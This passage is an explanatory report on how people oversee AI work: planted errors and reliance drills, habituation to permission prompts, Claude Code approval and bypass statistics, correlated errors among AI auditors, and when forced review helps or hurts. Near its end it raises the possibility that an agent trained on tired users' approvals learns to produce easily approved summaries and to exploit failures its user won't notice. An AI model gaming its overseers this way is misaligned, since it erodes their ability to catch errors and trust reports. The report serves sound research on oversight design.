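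What AI reviewers find also depends on which errors the experimenter plants. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), they reliably found textbook programming mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years. For bugs that break a trade's conventions, such as how insurers divide a yearly premium, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak notes that nobody knows how planted errors like these compare with the errors in real papers.

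The safest errors to plant are therefore copies of mistakes that the team missed in the past and that customers or auditors found later. These copies will resemble real mistakes, but they will leave out any kind that nobody has ever noticed.

Random audits can check the estimate. If nine errors remain among the 1,000 letters, re-examining 200 at random should turn up about two. Finding five or more would strongly suggest that the planted errors were too easy to spot.

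### Rare errors and false guns

Planted errors might also improve reviewing, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Later work found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. People who review the work of a good AI system are also looking for rare errors, although finding a wrong clause in a letter may not work like finding a knife in a picture.

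The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven things that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including a forced delay and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback, but this also made people report more targets that weren't there. The failure of the forced delay is another reason to doubt that a timed wait helps reviewers much when they expect to find nothing.

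Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the extra targets through the task instead. Students looked for a T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, improved detection in the ordinary displays without noticeably increasing false alarms.

In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Students improved somewhat at finding a letter even when it made up only 20% of the planted targets, and they improved more as its share grew. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that students improved because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had planted most often, not because they looked at more of the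 display.

This is a serious limit for AI review, because a team that plants only wrong amounts may train its reviewers to look for wrong amounts without helping them notice missing paragraphs. General alertness is also an unlikely explanation for the result, since more alert students should have found more Os too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, planted targets leave much of the problem unsolved.

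Airports have used planted errors on a large scale. Many countries require threat image projection, in which software inserts a false image of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Becker and colleagues report that US screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. They describe the system as mainly for training and monitoring, and say it may also improve detection of real threats. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not make breast screening more sensitive than having two people screen each image.

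### Keeping planted errors out of real use

A mistake planted in a letter could be sent to the recipient, whereas a false gun exists only on the screen. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure for handling this risk. In its example, a doctor reviews AI-written replies to patients' emails, and the AI inserts a small but medically important mistake in perhaps one email in a thousand. The system would block the doctor from sending anything during the drill, and a doctor who tried to send the faulty email would be told about the mistake immediately. Doctors could suspend drills when a reply was urgent. For work such as nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

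The block that keeps planted errors from reaching customers has to be very reliable. Suppose the insurance team plants errors in 50 letters a week and reviewers miss half of them. If the system fails to stop one missed letter in 100, about 13 customers a year will get a letter that the company deliberately made wrong. That is far fewer than the 520 natural errors that slip through in a year, but it would be much harder to explain. A safer method is to plant the errors in copies of closed cases, which no customer is waiting for. This adds about four hours of work a week, for 50 letters at five minutes each.

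Reviewers may easily recognise old cases, though, and any planted errors that follow a pattern. If they notice that test letters carry last year's dates, they can pass every test and still approve the rest unread. The measured catch rate then rises even though reviewers are catching fewer real errors. To check for this, the team could mix planted errors with natural ones found later and ask reviewers to tell them apart. If reviewers do much better than guessing, the planted errors need to change.

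Having an AI write the planted errors creates a different mismatch with natural ones. Hunter and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini give a wrong answer to a medical question and told it to be as convincing as possible. An error designed to persuade may be harder to spot than an accidental one. If so, the seeding formula will overestimate how many natural errors remain.

Planted errors do have one clear advantage under the cost-benefit rule. If 5% of letters contain one, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be caught on that 5% without an auditor. A penalty of 100 minutes per miss is then enough to make a five-minute check worthwhile, the same penalty as when auditors ask to see the check.

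### Trials on AI-generated work

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to test directly whether the prospect of a random audit makes people review AI output more carefully. Experiments often use planted errors, but almost always as a measuring tool. Hunter and colleagues outline a randomised trial with about 150 medical students, some of whom would get one or two drills with feedback, but report no results. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) had 25 people carry out 104 audits of AI-run research, but it tests how well auditors detect problems, not how reviewers behave when they expect an audit.

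The closest evidence on feedback comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

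Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they had reported high confidence that the code met every requirement. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. This suggests that showing reviewers their audit results may help, but every participant got the feedback, so practice could account for some or all of the gain.

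Any effect of a visible failure seems to have worn off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This comparison rests on 18 people and is only just statistically significant, so it needs repeating. If it holds, a monthly warning will do little to improve the reviews in between.

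### Blame and defensive rejection

A penalty for missed errors gives reviewers a reason to check, but also a reason to reject. With the 5,000-minute penalty from the earlier example, approving a letter unread carries an expected penalty of five minutes, which is as long as checking it takes. Sending it back to the AI unread might take one minute. A reviewer who cares only about their own time will therefore reject every letter, which catches all the errors but leaves customers without letters.

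This is why the sample should include rejected letters. The AI is right on 98% of them, so nearly every audit of an unread rejection will find that the reviewer was wrong. A penalty of 100 minutes for each wrong rejection would raise the expected time lost by rejecting unread to about six minutes, and checking would again lose the least time. Auditors can also ask to see the check, which works for both verdicts without balancing penalties.

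Audits for missed errors are also an unfair way to judge individuals, because they find so few errors per person. Suppose two reviewers each handle 5,000 letters a year, 100 of them wrong. The careful reviewer misses 10 of the wrong letters and the careless one misses 50. If auditors check a random 5% of letters, they have a 40% chance of finding at least one of the careful reviewer's misses during the year, and an 8% chance of finding none of the careless reviewer's. A manager who disciplines people on this evidence will sometimes punish the wrong person. The results are more useful for judging a whole team.

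*Comprehension Audits* argues that a failed audit should not lead to disciplinary action or affect anyone's performance review. Instead, the work stops until someone understands it. The audit still carries a penalty because the team loses time. For routine reviewing, spending 100 minutes redoing letters and discussing what went wrong would be a similarly mild consequence, and it is large enough under the rule. Losing two weeks' pay would be a punishment, and people who fear punishment have reason to hide errors they notice later.

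Planted errors can also cause resentment. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious if they think someone could trick them at any moment, or may start to distrust good advice. Some might switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. The researchers suggest explaining each drill afterwards and starting with simple warnings. Telling people in advance that tests happen, though not when, would probably also help.

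### Auditors who use the same AI

An auditor who asks an AI system whether the letter is right may repeat the mistake instead of finding it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two AI models both accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a share e of false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

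share that both accept = e² + r × e × (1 − e)

If each model accepts 20% of false claims (e = 20%) and their errors are uncorrelated, both would accept 4% of false claims. With r = 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from the same family, both would accept 9.8%. With r = 0.26, their average for models from different families, both would accept 8.2%. If each model accepted only 10% of false claims, both would accept 4.2% even with r = 0.36.

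Their measurements on 15 models agree with this. With one method of reading the models' internal states, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they did not. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). Using a different model is a sensible precaution for AI-written questions and tests, but these results suggest that it helps less than one might expect and that choosing a more accurate model helps more.

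*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar errors. Litvak's result is more hopeful, since pooling several systems raised the number of planted errors found from 71 to 93. But Litvak counted an error as found if any system reported it, and he did not measure false alarms, which would take up an auditor's time.

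Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require the auditor to know the correct answers. The auditor gives the AI a claim and its opposite, such as "the excess is above £200" and "the excess is £200 or less". If the AI accepts both, it must be wrong about one. In their worked example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of those pairs they also accept the true claim, which reveals the error. In the other four they reject the true claim, so the test can't distinguish their agreement from two correct answers.

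Human auditors can avoid some of this by recording their own verdict before they consult any AI. *Comprehension Audits* would let auditors use AI to prepare and to navigate the work, but would require them to question people and grade the answers from their own understanding. Audits done this way take longer, so they are practical for a 5% sample but would not be for every letter.

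## What happens when people meet the same check every day

Most experiments on forcing functions last less than an hour, so participants meet the forced step a few dozen times at most. A reviewer who handles 100 items a day meets it about 2,000 times in four weeks. Research on computer security warnings is the best guide to the effects of such repetition because some studies followed people for days or weeks.

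### How quickly attention fades

Habituation starts almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they repeatedly saw security warnings. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling. Two exposures are too few to learn that a warning is usually a false alarm, so the early drop is probably automatic rather than a judgement about whether the warning is worth reading.

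Reading time falls quickly with repetition. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures. Some of this decline is harmless, since people don't need 15 seconds to reread a message they already know. It becomes dangerous when the message looks the same but what it refers to has changed. A permission prompt, for example, has the same box and buttons whether the command inside is harmless or destructive.

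*When information security depends on font size* notes that people can also be habituated to warnings they have never seen before, if these look like familiar notifications. So if a team builds a new check in the same style as its old ones, reviewers may already be used to it on the first day.

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, used brain scans and eye tracking to follow habituation to warnings over five days. Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018) quotes the researchers as finding that attention recovered somewhat from one day to the next, but not enough to offset the decline over the working week.

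Warnings can still affect behavior. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* reports laboratory experiments in which fraud warnings made people slower to approve mobile payments, especially when the risk was moderate. The delay doesn't necessarily mean that they made better decisions.

### Changing the warning

A polymorphic warning looks different each time it appears. In the five-day experiment, people kept paying more attention to such warnings than to ordinary ones, and four variations were enough to produce the effect.

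In the longest test, which took place outside the laboratory, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) had people install Android apps over three weeks. Some people got ordinary permission warnings, and others got warnings that changed. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* reports that adherence to the ordinary warnings fell substantially, while adherence to the changing warnings fell much more slowly and was still high at the end. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the gain at 20 percent, but it is unclear whether this is a relative gain or a gap in percentage points. If people heeded half of the ordinary warnings, they would have heeded 60% of the changing ones under the first reading and 70% under the second.

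This is good evidence that variety slows habituation, but adherence only means doing what the warning advises, so someone who refused every app would have a perfect score. A new colour or layout can get a reviewer to look at a command again, but it doesn't help them tell whether the command is dangerous.

Varying the question would probably work better for AI review. For one insurance letter, a reviewer might have to find the policy page that states the excess, and for the next, say what the customer has already received. Neither answer can be reused for another letter, so the reviewer has to open the file each time. Varying the question would also spread attention across different kinds of error. However, the studies of changing warnings varied how a warning looked, so they support this only indirectly.

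Another approach is to make people do something before they can get past the warning. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work on "attractors", which temporarily block a risky action. People who encountered them were two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

Their own experiment gives less support for requiring a reply. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at scripted points, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. People without any help followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. Writing a response may not have made the warning less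 effective, but there is no sign that it helped.

The timing of a warning also matters. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-scan research by Jenkins and others finding that people tend to disregard messages that interrupt another task, and do so much less when the messages arrive at a quieter moment. So a programmer may give more thought to one review at the end of a task than to twenty prompts during it, though the review has to come before anything irreversible happens.

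### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have long used repeated computer alerts, and a high override rate among clinicians is a common sign of trouble. In Strom and Schinnar's warfarin trial, clinicians reordered the drug 43% of the time even after a hard stop.

The alert also lost some of its effect after the first three months, though perhaps not because clinicians got used to it. There were only 194 alerts for roughly 1,000 clinicians, so most of them can't have seen it more than once, if at all. If repetition did weaken the effect, the cause was more likely the number of hospital alerts in general. Clinicians may also have told each other which orders qualified for an exception.

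An override rate is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose an alert fires 200 times a month and ten of those alerts concern a real danger. A doctor who overrides 190 of them might have heeded the right ten, or might have overridden all ten. A high rate can mean that doctors have stopped reading the alerts, that the alert is usually wrong, or both. These problems call for different remedies, because making an alert more insistent would make things worse if most of its warnings were false. The hospital has to examine a sample of overridden alerts to find out which problem it has.

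### How people reduce the friction

Reviewers also find ways to do a repeated check faster. Someone who must type a reason 100 times a day will soon have a sentence that fits almost every item. The Copenhagen nurses who ticked the same boxes in operation after operation had probably settled into a similar routine. In both cases the record stays complete, so a manager who looks only at it will see nothing wrong.

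A standing permission tells the software to stop asking about a whole class of actions. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had created their own standing permission for shell commands, which are text instructions that run programs and change files. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The figure was 62% counting users who had ever bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

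Many of these permissions were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules that in practice allowed nearly any. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a standing permission. If they are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who created a permission allowed nearly any command. Otherwise, about half did.

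Carelessness is only one possible reason people turn off permission prompts. A developer who has approved the same harmless test 200 times has good reason not to want to be asked again, and some of the sessions without prompts may have run on isolated machines where little could go wrong. But the broad permission covers far more than that test and remains in force after the task is finished. A better design would make a narrow permission as easy to grant as a broad one and let it expire.

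These figures also change how much protection a check provides. A reviewer can only catch errors in items that still reach them, so

share of errors caught overall = share of errors that reach the reviewer × catch rate

The catch rate in Anthropic's experiment was 13.6%. If dangerous commands are equally common in sessions with and without prompts, and we ignore standing permissions, manual review would catch about 10% of dangerous commands. In a hypothetical case, a forced question doubles the catch rate but irritates people so much that only 40% of sessions still show prompts.

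| | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with a forced question |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that still show prompts | 75% | 40% |
| Catch rate when a prompt appears | 13.6% | 27.2% |
| Dangerous commands caught overall | 10.2% | 10.9% |

Nearly all the benefit has gone. An experiment in which participants couldn't turn the question off would have reported only the doubling.

Anthropic responded by asking users for approval less often. Its automated check handles most commands, and manual approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The check also suspends the broadest standing permissions until the user changes mode. At Gusto, a company that adopted the check because engineers were tired of prompts, about 10% of sessions included a block. If people see a prompt only in some of those sessions, habituation should be much slower. But they may also have lost track of what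 the system was doing by the time a prompt appears.

### Who still benefits

People differ in how much forced thinking they will put up with. Riva, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects professionals in fields such as medicine and law to be more willing to accept it than users of everyday applications, who "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands".

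The 2021 meal experiment suggested that people with a high need for cognition gain more from forcing, though the gap between the groups was uncertain. A later study, *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2026), is consistent with this. Its 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with biased AI advice. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition.

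Both studies hint that this group gains less, but they disagree about whether forcing works at all, since both groups improved in 2021.

The kind of error may explain the difference. In the meal task, people could spot the AI's mistake by looking at the photograph, but a biased recommendation can look reasonable in each case. Suppose an AI system labels 30 of 100 patients from one ethnic group as dangerous, but only 20 of 100 equally ill patients from another. The bias is visible only when someone compares the rates across many patients. Thinking harder about one file may not help, and a reviewer who shares the bias may find more reasons to agree with the AI.

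*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that need for cognition is a stable trait, so months of forced questions probably won't make reluctant thinkers keen. Keen thinkers may not stick with the questions either, since in the 2021 study they were the group that liked forcing less than ordinary explanations. If staff can turn the questions off, some of the people who gain most from them could be among the first to do it.

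### Whether unaided skill survives

A reviewer also has to know the work well enough to recognise an error, and may lose that knowledge if the AI does most of the work. In a survey of American health-care workers reported by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were concerned about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

The best-known evidence is a study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it for some examinations and not for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after, according to Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a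 growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers did not randomise the periods, so something other than AI may have changed. The most obvious difference between the patients should have raised detection, because the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. But Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which could have a large effect. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any fall in detection probably involved less serious growths.

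The researchers told The Hospitalist that most of the doctors' rates had fallen and that the fall was larger at centres with higher starting rates. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. But if a centre happens to have an unusually good three months, its rate will tend to fall afterwards with or without AI.

Sánchez found no other direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians, and a larger trial has since found none. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

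| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first and last phases. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce. The trial doesn't rule out a modest loss, because its margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

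Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that could reconcile the studies. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. The Polish result might reflect a temporary dependence that ends once doctors stop using AI altogether. Even a temporary dependence would be a problem for reviewers, because most of them will resemble the Polish doctors. They use AI every day and need their own skill when it fails.

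AI can also improve people's skills. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding growths improved faster. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, though it covered only six doctors.

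It is less clear whether working unaided first preserves ability. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes research in which people who wrote essays alone before getting AI remembered more and wrote better essays with it than people who had used AI from the start. This supports learning a task before handing part of it to a machine. It doesn't show that answer-first review maintains an existing skill, since writing whole essays is far more practice than typing a quick answer before each suggestion. Those who started alone also had stronger connections in the brain, but that isn't a measure of ability.

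Answer-first review has a clear advantage here because every first answer tests the reviewer's unaided skill. An organisation that stores these answers and later learns which were right can see that skill decline as it happens. With the other designs, it would have to take the AI away to measure this.

### Whether overseeing AI agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They write about AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal with little direction. Their argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare times it fails.

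They argue that an agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can read them, while the user is trying to get a job done and is also supposed to judge whether each step is safe. As requests for approval keep coming, the user begins to approve them without much thought and loses track of what the agent is doing. They add that over time the user gets less practice at the underlying work, which makes the agent's mistakes harder to recognise.

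Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a system has done well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals could teach the system to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even easier to approve. An agent might also learn which failures its user is unlikely to notice.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. People habituate to prompts and widely bypass them, which supports the part about approvals. The evidence for lost skill is weaker because it comes largely from studies of people who used AI for a task, not people who spent months overseeing agents, and the Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop only as a possibility.

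They propose six kinds of remedy.

| Remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction at chosen moments | Recording one's own view first, or saying what assumption an approval rests on |
| Fewer and better decisions | Asking only where human judgement is needed, or grouping related actions into one review |
| Monitoring the reviewing | Tracking review times and requests for more information, or planting errors |
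| Training | Regular practice without AI, or learning to notice one's own fatigue |
| Scheduling | Breaks, shifts, and rotation between work with and without AI |
| Changes to the job | Choosing reviewers who know the subject and gain nothing from approving, and dropping targets for volume |

Friction adds interruptions and the second remedy removes them, so the two work together only if forced questions are reserved for a few decisions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, and point out that breaks, rotation, audits and planted errors don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time. This is a strong reason to include some of them, because a forced question needs an alert person to answer it, while a scheduled break works just as well for someone who hasn't noticed they are tired.

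Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The distinction is persuasive, but the claim about speed is partly a prediction. Another objection is that clearer explanations and better records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but reply that a tired reviewer may not read them and that no interface can fix a shift that is too long.

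Monitoring how long reviewers spend on each item is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge people's performance. Reviewers who know that someone is timing them can also leave an item open for longer without checking it more carefully.

Review times are ambiguous. Suppose a reviewer takes 90 seconds per letter in the first week and 30 in the tenth, and approves 97% of letters in both. The reviewer may have stopped reading, or may have learned where the errors usually are. Planted errors can help show which. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors in the first week and 12 of 20 similar ones in the tenth, the extra speed probably comes from practice. If the count drops to 4, the team has good reason to give the reviewer a break, different work or more training.

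## When forced review lowers accuracy, and where to apply it

Even a fresh and attentive reviewer can make an AI's work worse. A reviewer who looks harder for errors finds more of them, but also finds fault with more correct work, and a good AI system produces far more correct work than errors.

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 95% of them right. As in the first worked example, assume that reviewers fix every error they catch and that every false override makes a correct result wrong.

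| | Ordinary review | Forced review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught, out of 50 | 10 (20%) | 25 (50%) | +15 |
| Correct outputs spoiled, out of 950 | 9.5 (1%) | 38 (4%) | +28.5 |
| Cases right at the end | 950.5 | 937 | −13.5 |

Forced review here more than doubles the catch rate, but 13.5 fewer cases end up correct. It also does worse than no review, which would leave 950 cases correct.

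### The break-even rule

Let e be the AI's error rate, ΔC the rise in the catch rate and ΔF the rise in the false override rate. Forcing improves accuracy only if

e × ΔC > (1 − e) × ΔF

In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285. Solving for e gives the error rate at which the two sides balance:

e = ΔF ÷ (ΔC + ΔF) = 0.03 ÷ 0.33 = 9%

So the same forcing function would raise accuracy with an AI that is wrong on one case in ten and lower it with one that is wrong on one in twenty. Forcing raises accuracy only if more than half of the extra overrides are right. In the example, it produced 43.5 extra overrides, and only 15 of them (34%) corrected an error.

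The balance shifts against forcing as models improve.

| AI's error rate | Points of catch rate needed to offset one point of false overrides | Rise in false overrides that cancels a 30-point gain in catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 7.5 points |
| 10% | 9 | 3.3 points |
| 5% | 19 | 1.6 points |
| 1% | 99 | 0.3 points |

The errors that a better model still makes may also be harder to spot, which would make ΔC smaller as well.

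However, forcing doesn't have to raise false overrides. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment on writing plans, the group that was asked no questions objected to sound drafts most often, although the differences between groups weren't significant. If forcing doesn't change the rate of false overrides (ΔF = 0), any gain in the catch rate improves accuracy, and the only drawback is the extra time it takes.

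Time and severity fit into the same rule. Let M be the cost of a missed error, O the cost of a false override, and t the extra reviewing time per case, all in hours and all counted for the organisation as a whole. Forcing is then worthwhile if

e × ΔC × M − (1 − e) × ΔF × O > t

If a false override wastes one hour and the forced step takes two minutes, then over 1,000 cases the extra false overrides waste 28.5 hours and the forced steps take 33. Forcing therefore saves time overall only if the 15 extra errors it catches would have wasted more than about 62 hours in total, or about four hours each. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents in companies, likewise treats supervision as a burden and reports it alongside reliability.

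A high M alone doesn't justify forced review, because O can be high in the same setting. For example, the hospital's hard stop on prescribing warfarin delayed treatment that some patients needed.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

A reviewer who is worse at the task than the AI will struggle to get more than half of the extra overrides right. The best-known evidence on this is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare results across tasks.

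| Performance of people and AI together | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with whichever was better, people or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. One study in the analysis used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

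Most of these experiments did not test forcing functions, and all of them predate today's models. Their results also varied widely, and other differences between the experiments explain only part of the variation. But as AI systems overtake people on more tasks, more reviewing will probably resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task.

Most later studies have found similar results. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect deception with help from a model that was right 90% of the time. They scored 76%, but would have scored about 89% by always following the model. Telling them how accurate and confident the model was did not close the gap.

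In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot. The chatbots raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but GPT-4o alone still did better than people using it. People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would. A forcing function that made such people more sceptical of everything would worsen this underweighting. The researchers estimate that correcting the weight would add 2.6 points to accuracy with GPT-4o and almost nothing with a weaker model.

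Kong and colleagues also show mathematically that a more capable AI can make a person less accurate. This happens when the AI relies on evidence the person already has. Suppose a doctor and an AI both base a diagnosis on the same blood test. The AI's agreement feels like a second opinion, so the doctor in effect counts the test twice, and may let it outweigh a scan that points the other way. For a person who ignores the overlap completely, a stronger AI can do harm when

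λ > 1 − β ÷ 2

where λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has and β is the weight they give the AI, with 1 as the ideal. At full weight, the danger begins when the overlap passes one half. At the weight measured in the study (0.285), it begins at about 86%, so distrust gives some protection against double counting.

In some cases, a reviewer who is weaker than the AI can evidently still help, if recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people checking the requirements for default judgments, which are court rulings made when a defendant doesn't respond. Unaided reviewers did worse than the AI on every requirement, but reviewers with the AI generally did better than either alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who could answer only about a third of quiz questions by themselves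 reached 81.7% in teams with two AI systems. Picking the best AI on the team for each question would have given about 75%. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from what both AIs had said, so people contributed mainly by choosing between the AIs' answers.

### What a successful experiment tells us

On the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman writes that research on forcing functions disappointed her: "all you have to do is interrupt people to improve their decisions?" If a simple interruption fixes the problem, people weren't deliberating, and the finding is of little use for helping those who are. Hullman writes that the harder cases are probably those where people reason deliberately but start from beliefs that mislead them.

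Hullman still sees some value in the research. In a follow-up comment, she suggests using a forcing function as a baseline, because its effect estimates how much of the problem is due to inattention. Suppose a new kind of AI explanation cuts overreliance by 15 points, and a plain pause cuts it by 12. Most of the benefit then comes from making people pause, and the explanation itself adds only three points.

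Comparing elaborate forcing functions with a plain interruption is also a useful test. The elaborate ones should do better, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. In the 2021 meal experiment, answering first did not clearly beat waiting or clicking a button. Questions about writing plans also did not clearly beat rating each draft twice.

The break-even rule suggests also testing whether a design catches more errors than a plain pause does, without introducing more errors into correct work.

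### Choosing by stakes and reversibility

If forcing review of every decision does harm, an organisation can require it only for the decisions where it is most likely to help. The simplest criterion is how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it.

Anthropic mostly follows this principle in Claude Code. It graded harm in real sessions on a scale where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The automated check never approves sending secrets or code to an outside destination. To do that, a user must leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still advises people to review the AI's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

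The type of action doesn't always show how much is at stake. Uploading code to the team's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one is a leak, so the check looks up whether the destination is public. A rule based only on the type of command would either interrupt people constantly or miss the leak.

Plans are another natural place for friction, because one plan sets the direction for many later commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single commands. They may review plans much more carefully, but these rates don't measure how many of the errors they catch. A developer might reject a plan with no errors because they prefer a different software library. If 10 of 100 plans were faulty, users could reject 39 plans and still miss half of the faulty ones. Anthropic could find out how well users catch errors by asking them why they rejected a plan, or by planting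 errors in some plans.

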